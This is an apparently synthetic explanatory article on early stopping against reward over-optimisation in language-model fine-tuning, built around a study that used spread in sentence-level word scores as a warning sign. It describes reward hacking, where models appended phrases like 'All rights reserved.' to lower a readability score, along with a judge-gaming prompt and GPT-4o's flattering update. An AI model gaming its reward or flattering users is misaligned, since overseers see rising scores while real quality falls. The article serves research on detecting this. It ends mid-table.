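# Early stopping against reward over-optimisation in language-model fine-tuning: growing spread in a proxy score as a warning sign

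## Why a rising score can hide falling quality

Early stopping means ending a training run before its planned end, or keeping an earlier saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) instead of the last one. People who fine-tune language models use it because the score that training raises, such as a readability formula, can keep improving after the text has begun to get worse. The training curves still look healthy when this happens, so deciding when to stop requires some other sign. One possible sign is a growing spread in the score, usually measured as its standard deviation across the sentences or samples that the model produces. *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (Wang, Sterman and colleagues, 2024) used this sign to pick a checkpoint of a model that rewrites scientific abstracts in plain English.

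### From imitation to reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model on pairs of prompts and finished answers, such as an abstract and a human-written plain summary of it, to make those answers more probable. The model learns to imitate its examples, so in principle it can learn to write as simply as the summaries it has seen but no more simply, as Wang and colleagues point out, though larger models in their earlier work did somewhat better than that.

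Reinforcement learning needs no finished answers, only a way to score whatever the model writes. One step runs as follows. The training program takes a batch of prompts and has the model write one or more outputs for each. A scoring function gives every output a number; the function may be a formula, a test with a right answer, or a reward model, which is a second neural network that has learned to predict human preferences. The program compares each number with the score it would have expected for that prompt, and the difference is the output's advantage. It then changes the model's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become likelier and outputs with a negative one less likely. The next step starts again with fresh outputs from the changed model, and a run may go through thousands of such rounds. In the textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,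 the core of the update is a single line, which in the notation of prompts and outputs reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives output y for prompt x, the gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make y more likely, and A is the advantage. Suppose the model writes four summaries of one abstract and they score 2, 4, 4 and 6. If we take the mean score of 4 as the expectation, the advantages are −2, 0, 0 and +2, so the update makes the last summary more likely and the first less likely. The last summary's quality affects the update only through its score, so if the summary earned its 6 by a trick, the update makes that trick more common.

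Two algorithms for this step appear often in the literature on over-optimisation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which takes several gradient steps on each batch of outputs and usually also learns a value function to estimate the expected score. PPO clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, often to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so pushing a well-rewarded token beyond that range in one round brings no further gain.

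GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value function and has the model write a group of outputs for each prompt. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example above, the four advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4.

Both algorithms commonly come with a KL penalty, which ties the model to its starting point. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and the program subtracts a multiple of it from the score:

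$$r_{\text{training}} \;=\; r_{\text{score}} \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\right)$$

The program estimates the divergence from the model's own outputs. For each output, it takes the log-probability under the trained model and subtracts the log-probability under the frozen copy. An output that has become ten times as probable contributes ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, which lowers its reward by 0.12 points at β = 0.05. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it began. Wang and colleagues give an extreme example of why the penalty is needed. If the reward favours common words, a model could learn to write "is is is" and get a high score for text without content.

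Researchers have set β in different ways. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per step. *Lecture 10*, from Lambert's course accompanying the textbook, describes a later move to a small constant β, and then to no penalty in many recipes for reasoning models and agents. The 2026 recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no such penalty. Lambert's group tried a small one while training an agent to work in a computer terminal, found that it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and left it out.

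### The proxy and the quality it stands for

Training raises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for quality. Quality is whatever people want from the outputs. For example, they want a plain-language summary to be accurate, complete, well written and easy to read. Quality cannot be measured directly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats "true reward" as an idealisation that researchers can only approximate with imperfect checks, such as expert review or independently written tests. Such a check is a held-out measure as long as it is not used in the training reward.

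Over-optimisation is training past the point where a rising proxy reward still goes with rising quality. Wahi gives a test for it that compares successive points in a run. Write Ĵ for the average proxy reward of the model's outputs and J for their average quality; the characteristic event is then

$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat J(\pi_t) \quad\text{while}\quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t)$$

In the usual account, quality at first improves along with the proxy score, because early in training the easiest way to score better is often to write better. Quality then levels off and eventually falls while the proxy score keeps rising, a sequence described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured curves of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

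The proxy reward and quality diverge because of an exploit, which is a feature of the output that raises the reward without improving quality. An exploit may do no harm at first. Wahi reports a case from a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval rate for a model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's precision at finding defects, which was the actual task, did not change. Because quality had not fallen, this was not yet over-optimisation by the inequality above, but anyone reading the score alone would have reported a large success.

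An imperfect proxy does not always lead to a decline. If a proxy equals quality plus a constant, every individual score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all outputs correctly and training can optimise it indefinitely. The harm depends on which outputs the errors favour. Wahi, drawing on work by Khalaf and colleagues about picking the best-scoring of many samples, lists four courses quality can take during optimisation: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. Ordinary early stopping is a remedy for the rise and fall. If quality falls from the first step, the best checkpoint is the starting model, and if it never falls, stopping early only gives up improvement.

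A KL penalty is limited for the same reason. KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, which is only a loose guide to damage. The model may move far in a direction where the proxy stays accurate, or it can move only slightly and still concentrate probability on an exploit that the starting model already produced occasionally.

### Why a validation split does not help

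Early stopping is an old remedy for overfitting. The researcher sets some data aside, scores the model on it at intervals, and stops when that score starts to fall while the training score still rises. This works because an overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones. Both scores measure the same task, so the gap between them shows the memorising.

An over-optimised model shows no gap between its training and validation scores, because it carries the habits that the proxy rewards over to prompts it has never seen. If short sentences raise the score, the model writes short sentences for the validation prompts too, and both scores rise. In the textbook's chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting by explaining that the model really does get better at the proxy, and the fault lies in the metric. A validation split that uses the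 same proxy therefore repeats the error. It can still reveal that the model has memorised training prompts, but a rise in both scores doesn't show whether the text is getting worse.

Detecting the problem requires a measure whose errors differ from the proxy's. In a 2022 experiment that Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human preference judgements in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other. This method reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but it would miss an error common to both halves, such as a general preference among the judges for long answers. It also can't be used with a readability formula, which has no training data to split.

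*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) changed the measure more radically. It fine-tuned image generators on one reward and scored the results with other reward functions, including on prompts absent from training. When a model was over-optimised, its score on the trained reward rose while its scores on the others fell or rose slowly. Two earlier image-generation methods used early stopping, but they relied on a person inspecting the images during training, which, according to the paper, does not scale.

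Even several independent measures can miss the property that is getting worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they wrote, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert's *Lecture 9* recounts that part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on offline benchmarks, and users preferred it in trial comparisons. Expert testers had said that the model "felt off", but no evaluation in the release process measured flattery.

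### A readability formula as the reward

The Automated Readability Index, or ARI, makes a clear example of a proxy because the whole of it fits on one line. The US Air Force's medical research laboratories published it in 1967, and its purpose was to monitor readability on electric typewriters, which could count characters more easily than syllables. The formula is

$$\text{ARI} \;=\; 4.71 \times \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} \;+\; 0.5 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} \;-\; 21.43$$

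where characters are letters and digits. The result corresponds roughly to a US school grade, so a lower number means easier text: 13 or below suits school pupils, and 14 to 18 suits college students. A training program that uses ARI as its reward must flip the sign.

Text with five characters per word and twenty words per sentence scores 12.1. Cutting the sentences to ten words lowers the score by five grades, to 7.1, without changing the vocabulary. Shortening the average word by one letter lowers it by nearly as much, 4.7 grades, but requires the model to find simpler words for technical terms. Splitting or trimming sentences is probably easier to learn.

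The ARI formula does not measure truth, completeness or grammar. "The drug helped all the mice" and "The drug harmed all the mice" both score −0.4, because the two verbs have the same number of letters. Reversing the order of the six words leaves the score unchanged, and repeating "is" six times gives a better score of −9.0. Because the formula uses averages, it also does not penalise omissions, so one short sentence can replace a whole abstract and score better than a faithful rewriting. When Wang and colleagues tried ARI as the only reward in pilot runs, some outputs shrank to a single sentence.

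Lambert considers rewards that verify a result, such as the answer to a mathematical problem, much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. ARI is also exact and has no learned parts with quirks, but this does not make it safer, because a correct answer is most of what people want from a solved problem, whereas a low ARI is a small part of what they want from a summary. Short words and short sentences do go with easy reading in most texts people write in good faith, but training searches for whatever text scores best, so the association may not hold there.

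### Three practices under one name

The phrase "early stopping" also has a narrower use in PPO, which has little to do with over-optimisation. PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch of outputs, and even with clipping these can move the model too far from the version that generated the batch. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of its teaching library Spinning Up, describes a simple guard against this. When the average KL divergence between the new version and the old exceeds a threshold, typically 0.01 or 0.05, the program stops taking steps on that batch, collects new outputs and continues training. In *An Empirical Investigation of Early Stopping Optimizations in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Dossa, Huang and colleagues (2021) found that PPO's performance is sensitive to the number of steps per batch and that this guard makes it less so.

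The guard limits the size of each update but not their combined effect. Each new batch resets the point of comparison, so a model can make hundreds of permitted updates in the same direction and become heavily over-optimised without ever breaching the threshold. The KL penalty differs because it always measures change from the frozen starting model.

Researchers can protect against over-optimisation by halting the run or by going back afterwards to an earlier checkpoint. A researcher deciding whether to halt has only the record so far to go on, and so benefits from lead time, a number of training steps between the warning sign and the damage. Someone choosing a checkpoint afterwards can see the whole record, including the damage, so a signal is still useful if it appears at the same moment as the decline or even a little later. However, this second approach wastes the computing time spent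 on training past the chosen checkpoint, and the researcher can choose only from the checkpoints that were saved.

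## A case from science writing: stopping when sentence scores spread out

Wang and colleagues trained their models until the text went bad, then went back to a checkpoint from shortly before. The team of librarians, information scientists and linguists wanted to make scientific abstracts readable for people without a college degree. Their preprint appeared in 2024, *Improving scholarship accessibility with reinforcement learning* gave a shorter account in May 2025, and a revised journal version followed that July. The reward is a short formula, so we can calculate by hand how much an exploit raises it.

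### Simple text without simple examples

The project began because simple examples were scarce. Wang and Clark (2024), in *Simplifying Scholarly Abstracts for Accessible Digital Libraries*, had fine-tuned language models on abstracts from the journal PNAS paired with their "significance statements", short summaries for non-specialists that the journal asks authors to write. The corpus holds 3,430 pairs: 3,030 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing.

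The statements are hardly easier to read than the abstracts. They average 18.1 on ARI, where lower means easier, and the abstracts average 18.9. The statements have shorter sentences (23.9 words against 25.4) but slightly longer and rarer words. A model trained to imitate them therefore learns to shorten sentences but learns almost nothing about replacing jargon.

Reinforcement learning started from Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, after supervised fine-tuning on these pairs. The fine-tuned model's summaries had an average ARI of 15.5, making them easier to read than its training examples but still college-level. A frozen copy of this model served as the reference for the KL penalty.

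### A reward with two parts

Pilot runs with ARI as the only reward had been unstable. Apart from the one-sentence outputs, many seemed easier but kept their technical terms. The team therefore replaced ARI with two separate measures, one for words and one for sentences. They called the method Reinforcement Learning from Accessibility Measures, or RLAM. The reward for an output is

$$r \;=\; 4.0 \times \max(W - 10,\; 0) \;-\; \beta_{SL} \times L$$

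where W is the average accessibility of the words and L is the average sentence length in words. A word's accessibility is the natural logarithm of how often it occurs per billion tokens of English Wikipedia. "Big" scores 11.8 and "colossal" 7.3, so "big" is about 90 times as common. For words outside the 100,000 most common, a small regression model estimates the frequency from the word's length and spelling.

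The team reported four RLAM models, with sentence-length weights β_SL of 0.05, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.2. At a weight of 0.2, cutting the average sentence by five words adds one point to the reward. Using words that are about 28% more common on average also adds one point, because ln 1.28 is about 0.25 and the word weight is 4. At a sentence-length weight of 0.05, the same five-word cut adds a quarter of a point. For comparison, the team trained a model called RLARI with ARI as its reward and all other settings the same.

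Training used PPO with the usual clipping range and four passes over each batch. Outputs could run to 241 tokens, the length of the longest significance statement in the training set. Any output unfinished at that limit received a fixed low score. This discourages text that breaks off, but it does not penalise a complete output that omits most of the abstract.

The KL penalty had an adaptive weight, following the 2019 method of Ziegler and colleagues, with a target divergence of 8 nats:

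$$\beta_{t+1} \;=\; \beta_t\left(1 + 0.01 \times \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-8}{8},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)\right)$$

The weight on the divergence penalty started at 0.2 and could move only between 0.15 and 0.25. Clipping limited each change to 0.2%, so the weight needed at least 112 updates to climb from 0.2 to 0.25. At 0.25, each extra nat of divergence lowered the reward by a quarter of a point. With a sentence-length weight of 0.2, shortening the average sentence by 1.25 words offset that. The controller could therefore slow the model's drift, but it could not hold the model at 8 nats if an exploit raised the reward enough to outweigh the penalty. The paper gives no figures for the divergence the runs reached.

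The team found these weights by search. They first checked their PPO code on a different task, changing the sentiment of film reviews. They then tried random values of the word weight and found that values near 4.0 gave stable learning. Finally, they adjusted the word weight and the KL weight together to prevent collapse and loss of meaning, so the reported runs were already among those less prone to these problems.

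### The plateau and the surge

During training, Wang and colleagues tracked the readability of the outputs on the 200 validation abstracts. It often improved, levelled off for a while and then began to "decline rapidly". This phrase is ambiguous, but it appears to refer to the grade-level score, in which a fall means easier text, because they explain that the model was giving up language quality and relevance "for extra improvements in readability". If so, the proxy score was improving unusually fast while the text was getting worse.

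This fall typically came with a surge in the standard deviation of average word accessibility among sentences. To calculate it, one averages the accessibility of the words in each sentence and then takes the standard deviation of these averages. The result is small if every sentence uses words of similar difficulty, and large if most sentences are ordinary but a few consist of unusually common or unusually rare words. The paper does not specify whether the team computed the deviation within each output or across the sentences of all outputs.

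The team took the surge as a sign of instability and reported the checkpoint immediately before it. They also ran each training set-up several times and chose the checkpoint by balancing ARI against semantic retention (how much of the original meaning survives) on the validation set. This gave them a direct, if rough, measure of quality, so the chosen checkpoints' good results could be due as much to that measure as to the spread.

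### Three words that lower the grade level

When the team read the outputs, they found short phrases added to the end of otherwise good summaries, such as "All rights reserved.", "(show more)" and "(PsycINFO Database Record)". These phrases add nothing to a summary, but each can count as an extra, very short sentence.

A summary with 8 sentences, 160 words and 800 characters has five characters per word and twenty words per sentence, like the earlier example, so its ARI is 12.1.

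Adding "All rights reserved." brings it to 9 sentences, 163 words and 817 characters:

$$4.71 \times \frac{817}{163} + 0.5 \times \frac{163}{9} - 21.43 = 11.2$$

The summary now appears almost one school grade easier, although its average word is slightly longer. All of the gain comes from the drop in average sentence length, from 20 words to 18.1. Adding "(show more)" as a tenth sentence lowers the score again, to 10.4.

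The phrase also raises the RLAM reward, by an amount that depends on the sentence-length weight. A drop of 1.9 words in average sentence length adds 0.09 points at a weight of 0.05, 0.38 points at 0.2 and 0.94 points at 0.5. The word part of the reward may offset some of this. If the three added words are on average one unit less accessible than the rest, they lower the summary's average accessibility by 3/163, or 0.018, which reduces the reward by 0.07 points. The net gain would then be about 0.02 points at the lowest weight and 0.87 points at the highest.

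The KL penalty also holds the phrase back, and a standard result shows roughly how far. For a fixed penalty weight β, the model that best balances reward against divergence multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by a factor proportional to e^{r/β}. Compare a summary with the same summary plus the phrase. If the phrase adds Δr to the reward, its odds grow by

$$e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

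With β at 0.2 and the word part left out, this factor is 1.6 for a sentence-length weight of 0.05, nearly 7 for 0.2 and over 100 for 0.5. If the starting model ended one summary in a hundred this way, the model with the 0.2 weight would tend towards six in a hundred, and a model with the 0.5 weight towards more than half. Real training only approaches this optimum, and a model can add several phrases to one summary, so these numbers are just a guide.

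They do agree with what Wang and colleagues saw. In the reported models, the phrases appeared in only some outputs, and their share rose steadily during training. In pilot runs with a weight of 0.5, the phrases appeared within the first few hundred iterations, and the optimisation collapsed after a few hundred steps, much as it consistently did in the ARI runs. The ARI formula also gives sentence length a coefficient of 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that too strong an incentive for short sentences draws the model towards these phrases before it has explored simpler vocabulary.

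The supervised model already wrote one of the three phrases, "(PsycINFO Database Record)", occasionally. It probably learned the phrase from Gemma-2B's original training data, since the PNAS corpus does not contain it. Reinforcement learning made the phrase more frequent, including on abstracts where the supervised model had not used it. The other two phrases appeared only after reinforcement learning.

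### The 0.6 level, and the spread as a reward

The journal version gives a standard deviation of word accessibility across sentences above about 0.6 as a rough sign that the trailing phrases are beginning to accumulate. Accessibility is a logarithm, so the words in a sentence 0.6 above the mean are about 1.8 times as common, by geometric average, as those in a sentence at the mean. A three-word phrase tends to fall far from the mean because its score averages so few words.

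The alarm level is easy to confuse with the standard deviation of 0.5 that the paper's results table gives for word accessibility, both before and after reinforcement learning. That figure measures variation across the 200 test abstracts, whereas the alarm level concerns variation across sentences. A summary could mix very plain and very technical sentences and still have the same average as every other summary.

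The team also tried adding the spread to the reward, so that training would discourage the phrases directly. This had limited success, which they attribute to the signal being too indirect for the model to learn from among other signals that vary with it. A standard deviation describes a whole group of sentences and does not identify the one responsible. A model can reduce the spread by dropping the trailing phrase, but also by making its sentences uniformly plain or uniformly technical.

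If the attempt had worked, training would have been rewarding low spread directly, so low spread would no longer have been independent evidence that the outputs were acceptable. The conference paper gives the same account of the plateau and the surge but omits the 0.6 level and this experiment.

### Quality at the chosen checkpoints

The team compared the chosen checkpoints with the supervised starting model on the 200 test abstracts. Two of their measures were automatic and were not part of the reward. BERTScore uses the internal representations of the language model BERT to match each token of the output with the most similar token of a reference text, here the human-written significance statement. The version they used combines how well the output's tokens match the reference with how well the reference's tokens match the output. SARI compares the output with both the original text and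 the reference, and measures how well the output adds, deletes and keeps the right words on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Sentence-length weight | ARI | Words per sentence | Characters per word | Word accessibility | SARI | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | – | 15.5 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 0.64 |
| RLARI | – | 12.6 | 16.4 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 40.1 | 0.64 |
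| RLAM | 0.05 | 13.5 | 21.0 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 39.8 | 0.62 |
| RLAM | 0.08 | 13.7 | 20.2 | 4.9 | 12.5 | 40.4 | 0.64 |
| RLAM | 0.1 | 13.3 | 19.3 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 40.3 | 0.64 |
| RLAM | 0.2 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 39.8 | 0.63 |

The best RLAM model, with a weight of 0.2, lowered the average ARI from the supervised model's 15.5 to 12.5, or from college to high-school level. The original abstracts averaged 18.9, so the supervised model had lowered the score by 3.4 grades and the RLAM model lowered it by 6.4. The paper's claim of a roughly 90% improvement compares these two reductions.

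Wang and colleagues attribute the gains of the RLAM models mostly to simpler words. The ARI formula supports this for the model with a weight of 0.05, whose sentences did not get shorter. But about half of the best model's gain came from shorter sentences. Its words became 0.3 characters shorter on average, which lowered its ARI by about 1.4 grades, and its sentences became 2.9 words shorter, which lowered it by about 1.5 grades. For RLARI, shorter sentences accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

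Some of that shortening may come from the exploit. The team names trailing phrases as the main shortcoming of the RLAM outputs, including those from the reported checkpoints. The exploit had therefore begun by the chosen checkpoints, though it did not yet dominate the outputs. Each trailing phrase lowers the average sentence length, so the true reading level of the best model's summaries is probably somewhat above 12.5. Correcting that figure would require the share of outputs with such a phrase, which the paper doesn't give.

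BERTScore barely changed, and the team concludes that meaning was probably preserved. The statistical test is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a non-significant difference does not prove that quality stayed the same. The paper's text also describes one-tailed tests for improvement, which cannot detect a decline, while the caption of the results table describes two-tailed tests.

BERTScore is also insensitive to this exploit. The team's token counts imply that the best model's summaries average about 135 tokens, if the counts cover the 200 test abstracts. If a summary of that length scores 0.64 and gains a trailing phrase of four tokens that match nothing in the reference, its score falls only to 0.63. Most of the outputs could end with a useless phrase without much effect on the average, so a steady BERTScore is better evidence against wholesale loss of content than against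 trailing phrases.

SARI rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points. The team calls the gains significant but marginal, though the table marks only RLARI and the RLAM model with a weight of 0.08 as significantly different. SARI combines three operations, and the team says it has no straightforward explanation for the change.

Three members of the team (a librarian, a computational linguist and an information scientist) also read each reinforcement-learning model's outputs for ten of the 200 test abstracts. They independently rated each output good, acceptable or poor on language quality, completeness and faithfulness, then settled disagreements by discussion, consulting the original papers where necessary. They found generally fluent language, no invented facts and none of the repetition that had been a problem in the earlier supervised models.

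Ten abstracts is a small sample. If a model misrepresented a quarter of all abstracts, there would still be about a 6% chance that ten random ones contained no errors. The annotators also found faithfulness difficult to judge. One original sentence reported that zinc ions inhibit the outward movement of a channel's voltage sensor, and the simplified version dropped the word "outward". Without specialist knowledge, the annotators could not be sure whether this distorted the finding, and in such cases they prioritised keeping the general meaning. They did not calculate how often they agreed, and acknowledge that they should have for language quality and completeness.

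Their rubric was also lenient towards the exploit. A summary ending with "All rights reserved." counted as acceptable if it had no other errors, on the grounds that such an ending has minimal impact on readability. This is reasonable for human readers, who skip the phrase, but adding it can lower the ARI score by almost a grade.

The RLARI result is perhaps the most encouraging for early stopping, because the bad reward produced a partly usable model before the run collapsed. Training on ARI alone consistently ended in collapse, but the checkpoint saved from one such run had nearly the lowest ARI in the table and a BERTScore of 0.64, the same as the starting model. However, its outputs often broke off unfinished, and its vocabulary was hardly any simpler.

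### How the models changed their wording

To see which tokens reinforcement learning had changed, the team also ran each trained model's output through the supervised model and checked how highly it ranked each token. In the RLAM outputs, about 88% to 91% of tokens ranked first, 8% to 10% ranked second or third, and 1.0% to 1.4% ranked lower. The RLARI model's output differed less often from the supervised model's top choices, with 0.5% of tokens ranked below third.

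Changing a few tokens is therefore enough to change the proxy reward a lot. RLARI gained almost three grades of ARI while keeping 94% of the supervised model's first choices. Replacing a comma with a full stop changes only one token but can shorten the average sentence considerably. The less stable reward led to fewer changed tokens, so counting them would have been a poor guide to which model was closer to collapse.

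In the RLAM outputs, the lowest-ranked tokens accumulated towards the end. The team interprets this as the models cutting redundant material there, since the supervised model tended to overstate a study's implications. The trailing phrases also come at the end, so they could explain part of the pattern. Separating the two explanations would require removing the phrases and repeating the count.

### What the spread has yet to prove

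Wang and colleagues published measurements only for the starting model and the chosen checkpoints, so there are no BERTScore, SARI or annotators' ratings for the checkpoints after the surge. They describe those later checkpoints from reading their output. Over-optimised checkpoints sometimes produced short or overly hedged statements that departed from the source, and later RLARI checkpoints deteriorated rapidly once trailing phrases appeared, usually shortly before training failed. These observations make the damage believable but do not measure how much quality the earlier stop preserved.

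The paper also doesn't compare its stopping rule with any others. The team could have kept the checkpoint with the best semantic retention on the validation set, stopped after a fixed number of steps, or watched only for the sudden fall in ARI. That fall typically coincided with the surge in spread, so plotting ARI alone might have led to the same checkpoint. The spread would add information if it rose before ARI fell, or if it distinguished a harmful fall in ARI from a genuine late improvement, but neither version of the paper tests these possibilities.

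It is also unknown how often the spread would raise a false alarm. The team says the fall in ARI "often" followed a plateau and "typically" came with the surge, but they don't count the runs. An estimate would need the number of runs in which the spread passed 0.6 while quality held, and the number in which quality fell without a surge. The team chose 0.6 by observing their own experiments and did not try it on a new model or corpus. It would probably need adjusting for text with shorter sentences, where each average is taken over fewer words.

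Finally, people chose the checkpoints after seeing how the runs had gone, when the start of a surge is easy to tell from an ordinary fluctuation. The paper reports no lead time, and it describes the two changes as simultaneous, so there may have been little or none.

Some of these gaps could be closed without new training. The team has published its code, training logs and model outputs, including intermediate outputs from the reinforcement-learning runs. If these extend past the surge, anyone could calculate BERTScore and SARI for them and plot both against the spread across sentences. Anyone could also use the outputs to count how many summaries ended in a trailing phrase at each stage. Estimating false alarms would also require the logs of all runs, including those the team did not report. Judging faithfulness would require new readers, preferably with expertise in the subjects and no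 knowledge of which checkpoint produced each text.

We can't tell from the logs what someone watching only the spread would have done at the time. To find out, someone would have to set a stopping rule in advance and apply it to new runs. The supervised model appears to be available, since the first author's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists one named gemma-2b-sft-sass.

### Other ways to restrain a readability score

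Part of the trouble with ARI as a reward is that it has no natural end. A summary at grade 8 earns more than one at grade 9, and one at grade 2 earns more still, whether or not anyone wants a summary at that level. Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, avoided this by rewarding closeness to a requested level. They used Flesch Reading Ease, a formula built from sentence length and syllables per word, in which higher numbers mean easier text. Their reward is

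$$R \;=\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\tilde r - \hat r)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where r̂ is the requested score, r̃ is the score of the summary and σ is 10 points. A summary exactly on target earns 1, one that misses by 10 points earns 0.61, and one that misses by 20 earns 0.14. During training, the program requested levels at random, so the model had to learn to write at any level on demand.

This removes the incentive to make the text ever simpler, but trailing phrases can still raise the reward. In the worked example above, "All rights reserved." would raise Flesch Reading Ease by about two points through sentence length alone. That increases the reward from 0.61 to 0.73 for a summary 10 points harder than requested, but lowers it from 1 to 0.98 for a summary already on target. A target level thus limits how much the model can use an exploit before the reward stops rising, and the limit works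 best when the model can already reach the target without one.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on news articles, starting from a version of the model Flan-T5 that they had fine-tuned to follow requests for a given score. Before reinforcement learning, its summaries missed the requested score by 15.1 points on average, and afterwards by 11.8. A third method missed by only 4.5 points on average. For each token the model writes, this method generates possible continuations of up to 20 tokens and favours the token whose continuation comes closest to the requested score. Because it involves no further training, there are no checkpoints to choose between, and errors cannot build up over thousands of updates. But it still searches for text that satisfies a formula, and generating so many continuations takes a lot of compute.

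They also measured the summaries with tools outside the reward, including BERTScore and two automatic checks of faithfulness to the article. Easier summaries tended to be less specific and less informative. This makes any held-out measure harder to use as an alarm, because some loss of detail may be a normal result of writing simply. If so, a content score would start to fall before any exploit appeared, and the researcher would have to decide how much loss is acceptable at a given reading level.

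Another approach is to discourage technical vocabulary during supervised fine-tuning. As Wang and colleagues recount, Devaraj and colleagues (2021) used a classifier to identify technical words from texts of different reading levels, then added a penalty that made the model less likely to use them. This improved readability by about one grade over ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues consider the technique rather rigid and think it may harm language quality. However, the model still learns by imitating complete human-written texts, so training is unlikely to teach it an ending that none of them contains.

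Another option is to add rewards for other qualities, so that exploiting one reward lowers the score on another. Wang and colleagues also report that Wu and colleagues (2023), working on long answers to questions, found that separate rewards for qualities such as relevance and completeness did better than a single overall reward. A completeness reward would probably have discouraged the one-sentence summaries from the ARI pilots. It would do less to prevent trailing phrases such as "All rights reserved.", which remove nothing from the summary. A grammar reward would not penalise that phrase either, because it is grammatical, and a relevance reward based on similarity to a reference would deduct very little for three extra words.

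## What a growing spread can and cannot reveal

Wang and colleagues treated a surge in the spread of word accessibility across sentences as a sign that their models were going wrong. Simple algebra shows when an exploit should and should not produce such a surge. The worked numbers below are illustrations, chosen to lie near the values in the readability runs. Only figures attributed to a named experiment are measurements.

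### Five kinds of spread

Someone watching a training run could plot at least five different standard deviations and call any of them "the spread of the score".

| Spread across | What stays fixed | What widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | One output | Uneven style within a text |
| Samples | One prompt | Randomness in what the model writes |
| Prompts | One checkpoint | Differences in subject or difficulty |
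| Reward models | One output | Disagreement between the scorers |
| Training steps | The set of test prompts | Real change in the model, plus sampling noise |

GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores across the group of samples for one prompt. If every sample in a group scores the same, all the advantages are zero, whether the samples are all good or all bad. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, therefore recommends watching the standard deviation of the reward and the share of groups in which it is zero. A wide spread within a group gives the model something to learn from, so growth in this spread is not in itself a bad sign.

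*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that the spread across reward models tends to grow during training. This spread shows only the errors on which the models differ.

The spread across training steps includes a good deal of chance. If fresh outputs for one prompt vary by 3 grades on a readability scale, the average over 200 prompts will vary by about 3/√200, or 0.2 grades, from one reading to the next even if the model has stopped changing. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a training curve shows only this noise from sampling outputs, because it uses the same questions at every step. A smooth curve therefore doesn't guarantee that a different 200 prompts would have given the same result.

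The spreads across sentences, samples and prompts add up in a simple way. Pick a prompt x at random, have the model write an output y, and pick one of its sentences at random. Let a be that sentence's score, ā_y the average for the output and ā_x the average over all outputs the model might write for the prompt. The law of total variance then gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(a) \;=\; \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x,y)\big]}_{\text{sentences in one output}} \;+\; \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(\bar a_y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{samples for one prompt}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\bar a_x)}_{\text{prompts}}$$

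Suppose the three standard deviations are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The variances are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.25, which add up to 0.45, so the standard deviation across all sentences is 0.67. That is above the warning level of 0.6 that Wang and colleagues suggested, although the standard deviation within a typical output is only 0.4.

The example is close to their case, because word accessibility had a standard deviation of 0.5 across their test abstracts. If they pooled the sentences of all outputs, differences between outputs would contribute about 0.25 to the variance, and an unremarkable standard deviation of 0.33 within outputs would bring the total standard deviation to 0.6. If they calculated the spread within each output, differences between outputs would not count. Anyone who wants to reuse the 0.6 level needs to know which calculation produced it.

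### How an exploit widens the spread and then narrows it

Suppose that a share p of sentences carry an exploit and that their average score differs from that of ordinary sentences by D. Within each of the two groups, scores vary with standard deviation s. Applying the law of total variance to the two groups, the part within groups is s². The part between groups is the variance of a quantity that equals D with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is p(1 − p)D². Together,

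$$\operatorname{Var}(a) \;=\; s^2 + p(1-p)\,D^2$$

With s = 0.4 and D = 2, the numbers come out as follows.

| Share of sentences with the exploit | Shift in the average score | Standard deviation across sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.45 |
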